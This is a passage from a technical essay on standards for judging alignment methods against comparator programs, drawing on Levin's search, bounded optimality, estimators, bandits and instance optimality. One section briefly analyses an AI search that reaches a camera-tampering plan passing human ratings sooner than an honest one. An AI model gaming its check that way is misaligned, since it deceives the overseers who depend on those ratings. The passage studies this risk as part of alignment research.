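Limiting the comparator's program length helps exclude programs with a hard-coded answer that would take a lot of luck to guess, but it doesn't exclude a program with a hard-coded lucky guess between two options.

### Levin's universal search

A standard can allow long programs as comparators but give the method more time to match longer ones. For one kind of problem, a single algorithm, published by the computer scientist Leonid Levin in 1973, can match every comparator under such a standard.

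The problem is to find a y for which g(y) = x, where x is known and g is a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. In factoring, for example, y is a pair of factors and g multiplies them, so a proposed pair is easy to check even though finding one may be hard.

Levin's search uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. In any such language, if every program of L bits receives a share 2^−L of the available time, the shares add up to at most one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

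1. In phase i, run every program shorter than i bits. A program of L bits gets 2^(i−L) steps.
2. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, compute g(y) and compare it with x. If they match, stop.
3. If no candidate matches, start phase i + 1, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

Because the shares add up to at most one, phase i takes no more than 2^i steps. Suppose some program of L bits finds a solution in t steps, including the time to check it. In the first phase that gives this program enough time, its allowance is no more than 2t steps, so the whole phase takes no more than 2 × 2^L × t steps. The earlier phases together take fewer than 2 × 2^L × t steps, so the total is below 4 × 2^L × t. Running all the programs side by side, without restarting them, would remove the factor of 4 and give a bound of 2^L × t. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid,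 2017) also gives the bound in this form.

The search does not need to know which program is the good one. Compare a short rule that works out the answer with a longer table that looks it up:

| Comparator | Length | Its own time | Factor 2^L | Bound on the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 15 bits | 1,000 steps | 32,768 | about 33 million steps |
| Table | 40 bits | 10 steps | about 1.1 trillion | about 11 trillion steps |

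The table is a hundred times faster than the rule, but the search may need over 300,000 times as long to match the table as to match the rule. A relative standard could use this difference by giving the method a budget of T steps and counting a failure only if some comparator that succeeds has 2^L × t no greater than T. With a budget of a billion steps, the method would have to succeed where the rule does, but not where only the table does. The standard is attainable for this kind of problem because Levin's search meets it, to within the factor of 4.

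Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, measures a program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. The rule scores about 25 on this measure and the table about 43. Levin points out that the measure applies to a single task, such as finding a short proof of one particular theorem, while the usual theory of complexity applies only to families of tasks. A standard that judges a method in each world separately needs this kind of measure.

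### Why the charge has to be so high

The method's compute allowance doubles with each extra bit of the comparator's program because a longer program can store a longer answer. A program that stores an answer of n patternless bits must be roughly n bits long. The method then gets about 2^n steps for each step of the comparator, which is enough to try every possible n-bit answer, so it never has to do better than blind guessing to match a comparator that has the answer stored.

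Trevisan (2010) proved in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the trivial-algorithm problem would return if the search's slowdown were much smaller, growing only polynomially with the length of the rival program. The proof concerns finding an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Like the rivals in the work on PageRank, each rival has an answer stored in its code, here a satisfying assignment for one formula. Such a rival is only a little longer than its formula and solves it almost immediately. A search with the smaller slowdown would therefore need only polynomial time for every satisfiable formula, so P would equal NP.

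A high penalty on program length makes the requirement nearly vacuous, because it excuses the method from matching too many programs. As Trevisan notes, Levin's search may be extremely slow on inputs that a program of about ten bytes solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, which allows a slowdown factor of 2^80, or about 10^24. Most useful programs are far longer, so a method would have to match hardly any of them within a realistic compute budget.

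Past experience can reduce the factor by which Levin's bound multiplies a solution's running time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend the bound to agents built on language models and argue that training data help by making useful programs shorter to describe. In their analysis, the greatest possible speed-up doubles with every bit of information that the data share with the solution. If the data supply 25 of the 40 bits in a solution, the factor falls from about 1.1 trillion to 32,768. Achille and Soatto also warn that a model with a reward signal and unlimited computation can solve tasks by brute force, without learning anything that carries over to other tasks.

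Hutter found a way to replace the large factor with an additive constant. His algorithm applies to any problem with a formal definition, and it divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10% of the time and lists all possible proofs to find those that show a program solves the problem within some time bound. The second also gets 10% and computes those bounds for the given input. The third gets 80% and runs whichever program has the lowest bound so far. For any program with such a proof, the total running time is at most five times the program's time bound, plus a multiple of the time it takes to compute the bound, plus a constant that does not depend on the input.

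Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check outputs, because it runs only programs that it has proved correct. It therefore suits matrix multiplication better than Levin's search does, since checking a product takes about as long as the fastest known ways of computing one. But the constant in its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". Trevisan adds that the rival programs with stored assignments have short proofs of correctness, so this constant cannot be made polynomial either unless P equals NP.

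### When nobody can check the result

Levin's search stops when a candidate passes the check, so its guarantee is only as good as the check. An alignment method succeeds if the system's behavior turns out well, and nobody has a fast and reliable test for that. Achille and Soatto limit their theory to tasks with a checker or a reward function, a restriction they call "admittedly narrow". Hutter's algorithm also faces this difficulty, because it needs a formal definition of the problem before it can prove anything. Hutter writes that the theorem "does not help at all" for poorly specified problems.

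An unreliable check can be worse than a slow one. In Christiano's first failure story, people give a faked video the highest rating. Suppose Levin's search used those ratings as its check, and the program for an honest plan was 40 bits long while the program for tampering with the cameras was 30. If both programs ran for the same time, the search would probably reach the tampering program about a thousand times sooner and stop there. Nobody knows whether tampering takes a shorter program, but the search treats every plan that passes as equally good, so it doesn't favor the honest one.

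Without a check, the search produces candidates but no way to choose among them. The designer could pick a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit until the program is complete, which gives any particular 15-bit program a 1 in 32,768 chance of being picked. Extra time doesn't improve that chance, whereas the method with a check was sure to match the rule if it had 32,768 times as long.

### When a failed trial does harm

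In factoring, trying a wrong candidate only wastes some time. In right-dark, the result of pressing a button is obvious at once, so the check is perfect, but a search that tries "always left" first causes the disaster before it can try anything else. More time to think doesn't help either, because the system has nothing to work out.

Small risks also add up quickly. Levin's kind of language can have as many as 32,768 programs of at most 15 bits, and the search may try the good one last. If each failed trial has a one in a thousand chance of doing irreparable harm, the chance of getting through the other 32,767 safely is less than one in a hundred trillion.

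Levin's guarantee applies again if the trials run in a simulation that correctly shows which actions do harm, because the designer then has a reliable check and the trials are harmless. In the dark, however, the simulation would need to include the fact that the right button is the safe one, and a system with access to that fact would not be in the dark. For an AI system whose plans people cannot follow, a simulation that shows the plans' true effects would already solve much of the problem that Christiano and colleagues set for their reporter.

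The bound also has a version for agents that act. Hutter mentions an agent for unknown environments that is superior to every other agent limited to time t and length l, and whose computation time is on the order of t × 2^l. It is a computable relative of AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which follows a Bayes-mixture policy that gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The agent avoids the problem of harmful trials because it does not try out every rival in the real world, but it can do this only by relying on those weights, which depend on the programming language.

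### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a critic can build the answer into the language. For example, a critic could change any ordinary language so that if a program begins with 0, the machine runs the rest of it as usual, and if it begins with 1, the machine prints a stored list of 100 choices and stops. Every ordinary program is now one bit longer, but the program that prints the list shrinks from about 100 bits to one.

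The usual definition of a universal machine allows this language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Ray Solomonoff's definition, under which a machine is universal if it can imitate every other machine when a fixed string, chosen for that other machine, is placed in front of the program. The altered language still meets this condition, because any string that worked in the original works again with a 0 in front of it.

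The counting argument also holds in the altered language, because there are still fewer than 2^81 programs of at most 80 bits. The language only affects which worlds those programs cover. But if the critic may choose the language after choosing the world, every world has a one-bit comparator, and the limit on program length no longer excludes any world. Both sides must therefore agree on the language before the critic chooses a world.

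The standard defense of description length is that the choice of universal machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, this constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. A few hundred bits make little difference for long strings, but they matter more when length appears in an exponent. Levin calls this "the big catch", because each bit that a language wastes doubles the search time, so twenty wasted bits multiply it by about a million. He suspects that human brains contain a very economical language, since people mostly agree about what is neat and what is cumbersome, but he admits that this is only a feeling.

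The defense may fail altogether for agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that no theorem of this kind is known for AIXI, and describe choices of machine that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. The Pareto criterion, which did fairly well on the four button worlds, therefore rules out no policy for that class.

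One could require a natural machine, such as one that a short program can simulate on some reference machine. But as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, this moves the choice to the reference machine. Two people judging an alignment method might still agree on a widely used programming language that neither designed for the purpose. That would stop a critic from building a table into the machine, although a common language can still arbitrarily make the program for "always left" slightly shorter than the one for "always right".

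### Bounded optimality

Another approach fixes the machine and looks for the best program that can run on it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start with a machine M and a set E of environments, each with a probability. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected value of the results when program l runs on M in an environment drawn from E. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V. The machine sets the limits on time and memory. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that takes too long to compute does badly.

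Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time. The memory holds about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is huge but finite, and at least one must have the best expected results in tournament play and therefore meet the standard, even if nobody can identify it.

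The best program depends on the environments. In another of their examples, one procedure takes 5 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.5, while a better one takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the system always has 8 seconds, it should use the slower procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slower procedure meets it only 30% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.21, while the faster one meets it half the time, for an expected reward of 0.25.

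Bounded optimality judges the rules in the button example well. If the four worlds are equally likely, the two rules that follow the light and press a safe-looking button in the dark succeed with probability 3/4, while "always left" succeeds with probability 1/2 and so fails the test. A rule that follows the light but presses the disastrous third button in the dark also succeeds with probability only 1/2, so bounded optimality rules it out too, which the look-alike sets did not. Adding worlds with a misleading light doesn't change these results as long as those worlds are improbable. But this approach relies on probabilities, which a worst-case critic who counts a failure "however improbable" has already refused to use.

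It also relies on E containing more than one environment. If E contains only right-dark, "always right" is bounded-optimal, and "follow the light, otherwise left" is not. If E contains a single chess position, a bounded-optimal program can print the best move without examining the position. A cap on memory doesn't prevent this, because storing one move takes almost no memory.

The statistician I. J. Good defined a kind of rationality that takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian read him as looking for the best deliberation for each decision separately. This coincides with bounded optimality only if the designer builds the agent for a single decision in a single situation. They instead judge a program by all the circumstances it may meet. Those circumstances have to be too varied for a lookup table that fits in the machine. A few dozen would not be enough,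 since 8 megabytes could hold stored moves for hundreds of thousands of chess positions.

Their asymptotic version covers environments of unlimited complexity and allows a constant factor in speed. Roughly speaking, a program meets this standard if it needs only a faster machine to match any rival in sufficiently complex environments. Formally, a program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* in the worst case if there are a factor k and a complexity n₀ such that, for every rival l′ and every n above n₀, the worst result of l in environments of complexity n, on a machine k times as fast, is at least as good as the worst result of l′ in those environments on the original machine.

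The extra speed can make up for not knowing the deadline. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, much as Levin's search doubles its allowances. In their example, this program running on a machine four times as fast is at least as good at every moment as the best program for a random deadline on the original machine.

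The asymptotic definition has two weaknesses for a worst-case critic. It compares one program's worst result with another's, and these may occur in different environments. If the four button worlds count as equally complex, all eight rules tie, as in the earlier worst-case comparison. A version that uses expected values avoids the tie but reintroduces the probabilities.

The definition's other weakness is that it fixes k and n₀ before the rival is chosen. This is harmless on a machine with limited memory, which has only finitely many programs. But Russell and Subramanian also apply the definition to ordinary computational problems on a universal Turing machine, which has infinitely many. For each n, some rival stores the answers to all inputs of size n and uses a slow method for every other size. Read literally, the definition requires l to match all of these rivals, up to the factor k, so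 l would have to solve every large input in little more than the time it takes to read the input and write the answer. For many problems, no program can do this. Choosing the rival first and letting k and n₀ depend on it fixes the problem, because any given rival's table covers only inputs up to some size, and n₀ can be larger than that. Levin's guarantee already uses this order, since its factor 2^L depends on the rival's length.

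## Excluding comparators with prior knowledge of the world

"Always right" is short and fast, so limits on length and running time do not exclude it from the comparison class, although it succeeds in right-dark only by luck. Statisticians, researchers who study repeated choice and theorists of algorithms all had to exclude such comparators before they could say which methods are best. Some of their rules require a comparator to do reasonably well in other worlds, which is a weaker requirement than full success in every look-alike world. Others require it to treat two worlds alike if they differ only in their labels.

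### The estimator that always answers 7

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate an unknown quantity θ from 25 measurements. Each measurement equals θ plus an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The obvious estimate is the average of the measurements. Its variance is 5²/25 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1 whatever θ is.

A rival estimator always answers 7, whatever the measurements are. Its squared error is (θ − 7)², so it beats the average of the measurements whenever θ is within 1 of 7.

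| True value of θ | Expected squared error of the average | Squared error of "always 7" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 17 | 1 | 100 |

For every θ, some constant estimator is exactly right. A method that had to match all of them would need zero error at every θ, which is impossible with noisy measurements.

One remedy is to allow only *unbiased* estimators as comparators. Their answers average out to θ over many repetitions, whatever θ is. "Always 7" does this only when θ is 7, so it doesn't qualify. If the errors follow a normal distribution, no unbiased estimator has a lower expected squared error than the sample average at any θ, so the sample average meets this standard.

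But requiring unbiasedness also excludes sensible estimators. Consider one that takes 90% of the average and adds 10% of 7. Its expected squared error is 0.81 + 0.01(θ − 7)², which is below 1 whenever θ is within about 4.4 of 7 and is still only 1.81 when θ is 17. Anyone with a reason to expect a value near 7 might use it. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein found a more striking example for estimating three or more quantities from normal data. Their estimator pulls all the averages toward a fixed point by an amount that depends on the data, and this lowers the total expected squared error whatever the true values are. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of point, but the estimator is biased and so could not serve as a comparator.

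Requiring unbiasedness sometimes leaves only an absurd comparator. Suppose phone calls arrive at random at a steady rate, and we want to use the number of calls in one hour to estimate the probability that the next two hours will bring none. The only unbiased estimator equals 1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. After an hour with 20 calls, its estimate is 1, which means that two hours without a call are certain.

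*Equivariance* excludes the constant estimator for a different reason. The zero point of a scale is often arbitrary, so if we add 10 to every measurement, the estimate should also rise by 10, as the average does. The estimator "always 7" fails this requirement. When θ shifts, the measurements and an equivariant estimate shift with it, so the expected squared error is the same at every θ. An equivariant estimator therefore can't do especially well at one value, as "always 7" does when θ is 7. We can compare two equivariant estimators by comparing two numbers, and for normal errors the average has the lowest expected squared error of any equivariant estimator.

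This argument assumes that every shifted world is possible. If θ is the weight of a parcel, it can't be negative, so replacing negative averages with zero gives a better estimator. Requiring equivariance excludes this estimator because it uses common knowledge about weights.

### The hardest nearby alternative

Requiring a comparator to do tolerably well elsewhere in the long run may not be enough to exclude prior knowledge. The standard example is an estimator that the statistician J. L. Hodges devised and Lucien Le Cam reported in 1953. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) gives its general form, which returns the average of n measurements unless that average falls within a small distance of a value c chosen in advance, in which case it returns c. Hodges used c = 0 and a distance of n^(−1/4).

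Let c be 7, and let each measurement have standard deviation 1. If θ is exactly 7, the estimator eventually returns 7 almost every time. If θ is anything else, the distance eventually becomes too small to matter, and the estimator behaves like the average. The estimator's long-run behavior is therefore never worse than the average's at any fixed θ, and it is far better at 7.

The estimator can be much less accurate than the average when θ is near 7 but not equal to it. With 10,000 measurements, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the estimator answers 7 whenever the average is within 0.1 of 7. If θ is 7.05, the estimator almost always answers 7, and its squared error is 25 times that of the average. With 100 million measurements and θ at 7.005, its squared error is 2,500 times that of the average. More data make the worst case worse relative to the average but also move it closer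 to 7, so no fixed θ stays in the bad region. A requirement to do tolerably well elsewhere must therefore apply at each sample size, because this estimator would meet one that applied only in the long run in each world.

*Local minimax* comparison applies at every sample size. To set the benchmark at θ = 7, we pair 7 with another candidate value and allow rival estimators to use the fact that the truth is one of the two. For each pair, we find the lowest expected squared error that a rival can guarantee in both cases. The benchmark is the largest of these errors across all candidates. A candidate very close to 7 gives a small error because confusing the two matters little, and a distant one does too because the data easily rule it out. In the example with 25 measurements, the hardest candidate is about 2.5 away from 7, and the benchmark is about 0.48. "Always 7" can't lower this benchmark,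 because its squared error is 6.25 if the truth is 9.5. The average has an expected squared error of 1, which is within a factor of about 2.1 of the benchmark at every θ.

*Instance-Optimal Differentially Private Estimation* (2022) credits a benchmark of this kind to Donoho and Liu (1987). The paper explains that the benchmark is justified because any estimator that beats it at one distribution has error at least as large as the benchmark at another. This penalty is mild, since the estimator might only tie with the benchmark at the second distribution. A stronger result, that the estimator does strictly worse somewhere, holds only for some families of distributions and seems to need further assumptions in general.

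### Always pulling the same arm

In a *bandit problem*, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs. The player's regret is how much less they expect to earn than if they always pulled the best arm. If arm 1 pays one unit with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, the rule "always pull arm 1" has zero regret. If the probabilities were swapped, the same rule would have a regret of 0.1 units per pull, or 100 units over 1,000 pulls.

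Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered only rules whose regret after n pulls grows more slowly than n^a, for every positive a and every fixed set of payoff probabilities. This excludes "always pull arm 1", whose regret is proportional to n whenever arm 2 is better.

They proved that any rule that meets the condition has a regret of at least about C ln n in the long run. For two arms, C is the gap between the payoff probabilities divided by I(p, q), where p is the worse probability and q the better one:

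I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. C is therefore 0.1/0.0204, or about 4.9. For a million pulls, the formula gives about 677 pulls of the worse arm and a regret of about 68.

The proof compares this world with one where arm 2's average reward is slightly more than 0.6, so the rule must pull arm 2 almost every time. The two worlds differ only in arm 2, so only pulls of arm 2 can distinguish them. In the original world, each of these pulls shifts the log-likelihood ratio by about 0.0204 on average in favor of that world. The rule must only very rarely abandon arm 2 by mistake in the second world, so it needs odds of roughly n to 1 against that world before it stops pulling arm 2. That takes about ln n/0.0204 pulls, or 49 ln n. "Always pull arm 1" avoids these pulls only because it does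 badly in the second world.

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that reach the bound, so the standard is attainable in the long run. Their rules normally pull the arm with the highest average payoff among those already pulled often, but pull another arm when an optimistic estimate of its payoff is at least as high as that average.

The amount of tolerance matters a great deal. Lai and Robbins call a rule *consistent* if its average reward approaches that of the best arm in every world. They describe a simple consistent rule, which Robbins had proposed earlier, that pulls whichever arm has the higher average so far, except in rounds reserved in advance for one arm or the other. Suppose we reserve rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for arm 1, but only rounds 2, 5, 17, 257, 65,537 and so on for arm 2. The rule is still consistent because both arms have infinitely many reserved rounds. But only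 five of the first million rounds are reserved for arm 2, and when arm 1 is better, the rule's regret after n rounds grows only like ln ln n.

A mirror-image rule does equally well whenever arm 2 is better. If a method matched both rules to within a constant factor, its regret would grow more slowly than ln n in every world. It would satisfy Lai and Robbins's condition while violating the bound that follows from it, so no such method exists. The standard is therefore unattainable if every consistent rule is allowed as a comparator.

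Comparing algorithms by their worst cases instead makes the requirement vacuous again. Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) showed that, under fairly mild conditions on which pairs of arms are possible, for every rule and every n there is a pair on which the rule's regret is almost as large as that of random guessing. Random guessing therefore nearly matches the best achievable worst-case regret.

Even Lai and Robbins's bound gives little information about early decisions. In *Explore First, Exploit Next*, Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove that regret at first grows almost in proportion to the number of pulls, because the player has too little data to tell the arms apart. Regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase, which may not be reached in practice. They simulated a popular rule, Thompson sampling, on six arms that gave a reward between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Its regret stayed below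 Lai and Robbins's lower bound except over extremely long runs.

### Rivals that must check their answers

Theorists of algorithms usually require every comparator to be correct on every input, and then compare costs. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* applies this to databases in which each object has a grade in several sorted lists, such as how red it is and how round. The task is to find the object with the best combined grade. A program can read down a list from the top or look up the grade of a particular object. The paper's threshold algorithm works as follows:

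1. Read down all the lists in parallel. Look up each new object's grades in the other lists and compute its combined grade.
2. Combine the grades at the current depth of each list. No unseen object can have a higher combined grade than this threshold.
3. Stop when the best object found so far reaches the threshold.

Requiring a comparator to be correct on every database excludes a program that only prints the winner's name, but still allows one that guesses the winner and checks the guess. Suppose two lists rank 1,000,001 objects in opposite orders, and an object's combined grade is the lower of its two grades. The top 500,001 objects in each list have grade 1 and the others have grade 0, so only the object in the middle of both lists has a combined grade of 1. A comparator that looks up that object first can stop after two reads, because no grade exceeds 1. If its guess fails, it can run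 the threshold algorithm, so it is correct on every database. An algorithm that starts from the top of the lists must read at least 500,001 entries to reach the winner. No algorithm is instance optimal if such comparators are allowed.

The paper therefore excludes algorithms that make "wild guesses", which means looking up an object before meeting it in a sorted list. The threshold algorithm is instance optimal against the algorithms that remain. With two lists and both kinds of read counted equally, it makes at most four times as many reads as any of them, plus a constant. The exclusion is unnecessary if no two objects share a grade in the same list and the combined grade rises whenever all of an object's grades rise. Under those conditions, even an algorithm that guesses the winner has to read enough to rule out the other objects.

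The same problem arises in checking whether a list contains a duplicate. *Instance-Optimality of Bidirectional PageRank Estimation* describes a rival algorithm that compares the entries at two stored positions, reports a duplicate if they match, and otherwise searches the whole list. An instance-optimal algorithm would have to find a duplicate within some fixed number of steps C whenever there was one. We could then run it for C steps on any list and answer "no duplicate" if it had found none. This would settle lists of any length in constant time, which is impossible because ruling out duplicates requires reading a large share of the entries.

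*Quick(er)sort and optimal adaptivity* (2025) points out that in sorting, there can be a similar competing algorithm tuned to each possible order of the input. If 1,000 items arrive in the order it is tuned to, the algorithm confirms this with 999 comparisons, and otherwise it sorts them normally. Any sorting method that works by comparing items needs about 8,530 comparisons in the worst case.

*Instance Optimal Geometric Algorithms* removes this advantage by hiding the order of the input from the comparator. In the *order-oblivious* version, an algorithm's cost on a set of items is its longest running time over all orders of the items. In the *random-order* version, its cost is the average over those orders. Storing the positions of the duplicates no longer helps, because the duplicates are just as likely to be anywhere else. An instance-optimal algorithm for the convex hull exists under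 both definitions, and in the plane it is a version of one published in 1986.

The standard is still demanding on easy inputs. Consider the related problem of finding every point in a set that no other point exceeds in both coordinates. The best possible time is proportional to n if one point exceeds all the others, and to n log n if no point exceeds any other. The method must be fast whenever the set itself is easy, but it doesn't have to match an algorithm that benefits from the points being listed in a particular order.

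*Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection* (2025) calls instance optimality without limits on the comparator's prior knowledge "almost always provably unattainable". It also describes *universal optimality*, which fixes one part of the input and takes the worst case over the rest. Whoever sets the standard must then choose which part the comparator may have prepared for.

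What comparators may know in advance can determine whether an algorithm counts as instance optimal. *Instance-Optimality of Bidirectional Dijkstra on Simple Graphs* (Bertram, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network by searching outward from both ends. Its comparators may know the answer in advance but must verify it. In networks of two-way links, the algorithm is instance optimal if the links at each junction appear in random order. If the order is fixed, a comparator can exploit it, and on some networks the algorithm is slower than the comparator by a factor that grows like the cube root of the number of junctions. No other algorithm can guarantee a better factor.

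The set of valid inputs also affects whether instance optimality is possible. A rival must be correct on every valid input, so adding inputs can only make the existing ones harder to verify. But if links may have length zero, some of the new inputs are very easy to verify. On these, a rival with a zero-length route built in only has to check that route, because no route can be shorter, so no algorithm can be instance optimal on them.

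### Relabeling the buttons

In the button example, the natural relabeling swaps left and right, so left-dark becomes right-dark and left-lit becomes right-lit. As in the random-order definition, a rule's score in a world is its average chance of success across that world and its mirror image. Any algorithm can be a comparator, and the method must match the best score.

| Rule | Score in the dark worlds | Score in the lit worlds |
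|---|---|---|
| Follow the light, otherwise left | 1/2 | 1 |
| Follow the light, otherwise right | 1/2 | 1 |
| Follow the light, otherwise toss a coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Follow the light, otherwise press the disastrous third button | 0 | 1 |

No rule can score more than 1/2 in the dark, so the first three rules pass and the last two fail. Under this standard, a rule can pass despite an unlucky guess, but not if it fails to use the light. Pressing the third button also counts as a failure, which it did not under the look-alike sets. "Always right" is still a comparator, but it no longer gets full credit for happening to be correct in right-dark.

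The order-oblivious definition is stricter. If a rule's score is its worst result over a world and its mirror image, both fixed guesses score zero in the dark, while a coin toss still scores 1/2, so only the coin toss would pass. This would make sense if an opponent knew the rule and chose the world, since a coin toss is the only choice the opponent couldn't exploit.

Statisticians also have a milder condition, *local minimality*. *Instance-Optimal Private Density Estimation in the Wasserstein Distance* (2024) explains that, for each rival, a locally minimal method must be competitive in at least one world near the actual one. If the two dark worlds count as near each other, "follow the light, otherwise left" passes in right-dark, because no rival beats it in left-dark. A rule that presses the third button in the dark fails, because a coin toss beats it in both dark worlds.

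Relabeling works less well once the two misleading-light worlds are included. Swapping left and right turns each of them into the other but never into a world with an honest light. The rule "press the button without the light, and toss a coin in the dark" treats left and right alike, so relabeling does not exclude it, and it scores 1 in the misleading worlds. A method must therefore succeed both where the light is honest and where it misleads, which is impossible because its inputs are the same in both cases.

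We could also add a relabeling that moves the light to the other button but leaves the safe button where it is. All four worlds with a light then form one group. Each of the eight fixed rules succeeds in exactly two of these worlds, so the rules tie and "always left" passes again. The choice of relabelings therefore determines whether a comparator may know what the light means.

### What a comparator may know

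A comparator can treat all labels alike and still know a lot about the world. Suppose a bandit player knows that one arm gives a reward with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, but not which is which. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) describes a rule that tries each arm once, then pulls the arm with the higher average if that average is above the midpoint of 0.55, and otherwise pulls both. With a gap of Δ between the arms, the rule's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, which is about 160 here, however long the game lasts. If the player knows only the gap, regret must still grow logarithmically in the worst case.

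Relabeling the arms does not exclude this rule, because it treats both alike, but Lai and Robbins's condition does exclude it. If the arms paid with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, both averages would soon stay below 0.55, and the player would keep pulling both arms and lose about 0.05 per pull forever. The rule is a fair comparator if the manufacturer printed the two numbers on the machine, because the method should then have used them too. If the critic supplied them after choosing the world, the rule is a hard-coded algorithm with a little learning added.

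It is hard to restrict a comparator to the information the method has, even when both are given the same facts. *Instance-Optimality of Single-Pair Personalized PageRank* (Bertram, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) considers random walks on a network of pages. The walk stops at each page with a fixed probability, and the task is to estimate the chance that a walk from one given page ends at another. If the total number of pages is unknown, the paper's algorithm is instance optimal up to logarithmic factors. If the method and its comparators are all given the total, no algorithm achieves this on networks with many links per page. A comparator built for one network can go straight to a page that links to every other page, count its links, and use the total to work out at once where they all lead. A general method has the same total but doesn't have the location of that page, so the total helps it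 less.

Requiring comparators to verify their answers avoids having to sort reasonable beliefs from unreasonable ones. A comparator may use any assumption, provided it checks the assumption before relying on it. Bertram and colleagues apply this to A* search, which finds shortest routes by using estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. With good estimates, A* can beat the two-ended search. But checking that the estimates are consistent means reading every link, so in practice people trust them without checking. That makes A* an unfair comparator, because its correctness depends on an assumption that the two-ended search doesn't make.

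This works because a route or a sorted list can be checked. In the dark, the system can't verify which button is safe, and even "follow the light" relies on an unverified belief that the light is accurate. A learner that made no assumptions would have no reason to prefer following the light to doing the opposite. Every useful learner has some such bias, so prior knowledge can't by itself disqualify a comparator. Instead, people can agree on a set of worlds and relabelings before the critic picks a world, and exclude any advantage that depends on knowing more than that.

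### When one failure is a catastrophe

In these fields, a wrong guess usually only wastes time or reduces accuracy. When a tuned sorting program guesses wrong, it sorts the list normally and finishes a little later. Lai and Robbins's condition is more permissive than it sounds. Over a million pulls, it allows hundreds of pulls of the worse arm, and in the long run it requires them. If each of those pulls carried even a small risk of irreparable harm, the risk would add up.

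An AI system may also have a harmless fallback, such as pressing nothing, which achieves nothing but harms nobody. We could then require comparators to avoid disaster in every world but let them fail harmlessly in some. "Always right" is excluded because it causes a disaster in left-dark. "Follow the light, otherwise press nothing" qualifies, so a method must succeed in the lit worlds. No qualifying comparator succeeds in the dark worlds, so the method may fail there too, but it should not be excused for a disaster that pressing nothing would have avoided. Even a lucky guess in the dark is reckless under this standard, because the same rule causes a disaster in the other dark world.

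This version is close to requiring that algorithms be correct on every input, with the harmless action corresponding to the slow but reliable search. But if the worlds with a misleading light are included, following the light can also cause a disaster. This leaves only comparators that never press a button when they see a light, so a system that never does anything meets the standard.

If no action is harmless, "tolerable elsewhere" has to mean a limited probability of disaster. Suppose a comparator for one dark world may cause a disaster in the other with probability at most d. It receives the same inputs in both worlds, so its chances of success in the two add up to at most 1. A comparator for right-dark must succeed in left-dark with probability at least 1 − d, so it can succeed in right-dark with probability at most d. If d is 1%, a method needs only a 1% chance of success in each dark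 world, which is very little. If d is 1/2, it must do as well as a coin toss. If d is above 1/2, no method can meet the standard, because the required chances of success in the two worlds add up to more than 1.

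## Requiring a comparator that someone could write down

"Always right" succeeds in right-dark only by luck, since it fails in left-dark. But as in the halting example, a stored answer to a mathematical question can be just as lucky and still be correct in every possible world. Suppose a sign says that the left button is safe if the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is even, and the right button is safe if it is odd. No known method could compute this digit. Yet one of the two policies, "always left" or "always right", succeeds in every world with this sign, because pi has the same digits in all of them.

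None of the earlier restrictions excludes the program that happens to be correct, because it is short and fast and succeeds in every look-alike world. Relabeling the buttons doesn't exclude such a program either. Suppose some signs swap the buttons, so that the right one is safe if the digit is even. A program that reads the sign and stores one bit, the digit's parity, succeeds with both kinds of sign and treats left and right alike. The relative standard therefore requires the method to press the safe button.

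One response is that a comparator should count only if someone could identify it with the knowledge and effort available, not merely because it exists. Anyone can write down both "always left" and "always right", but nobody can tell which of them works.

### Two inputs with the same hash

Cryptographers have the same problem with hash functions, which turn strings of any length into short strings of a fixed length. Software uses the outputs as fingerprints for files and messages, so it should be hard to find a *collision*, a pair of different inputs with the same output. The widely used SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, but there are 2^257 inputs of 257 bits, so at least two of these inputs must share an output. A program therefore exists that stores two such inputs, 514 bits in total, and prints them immediately.

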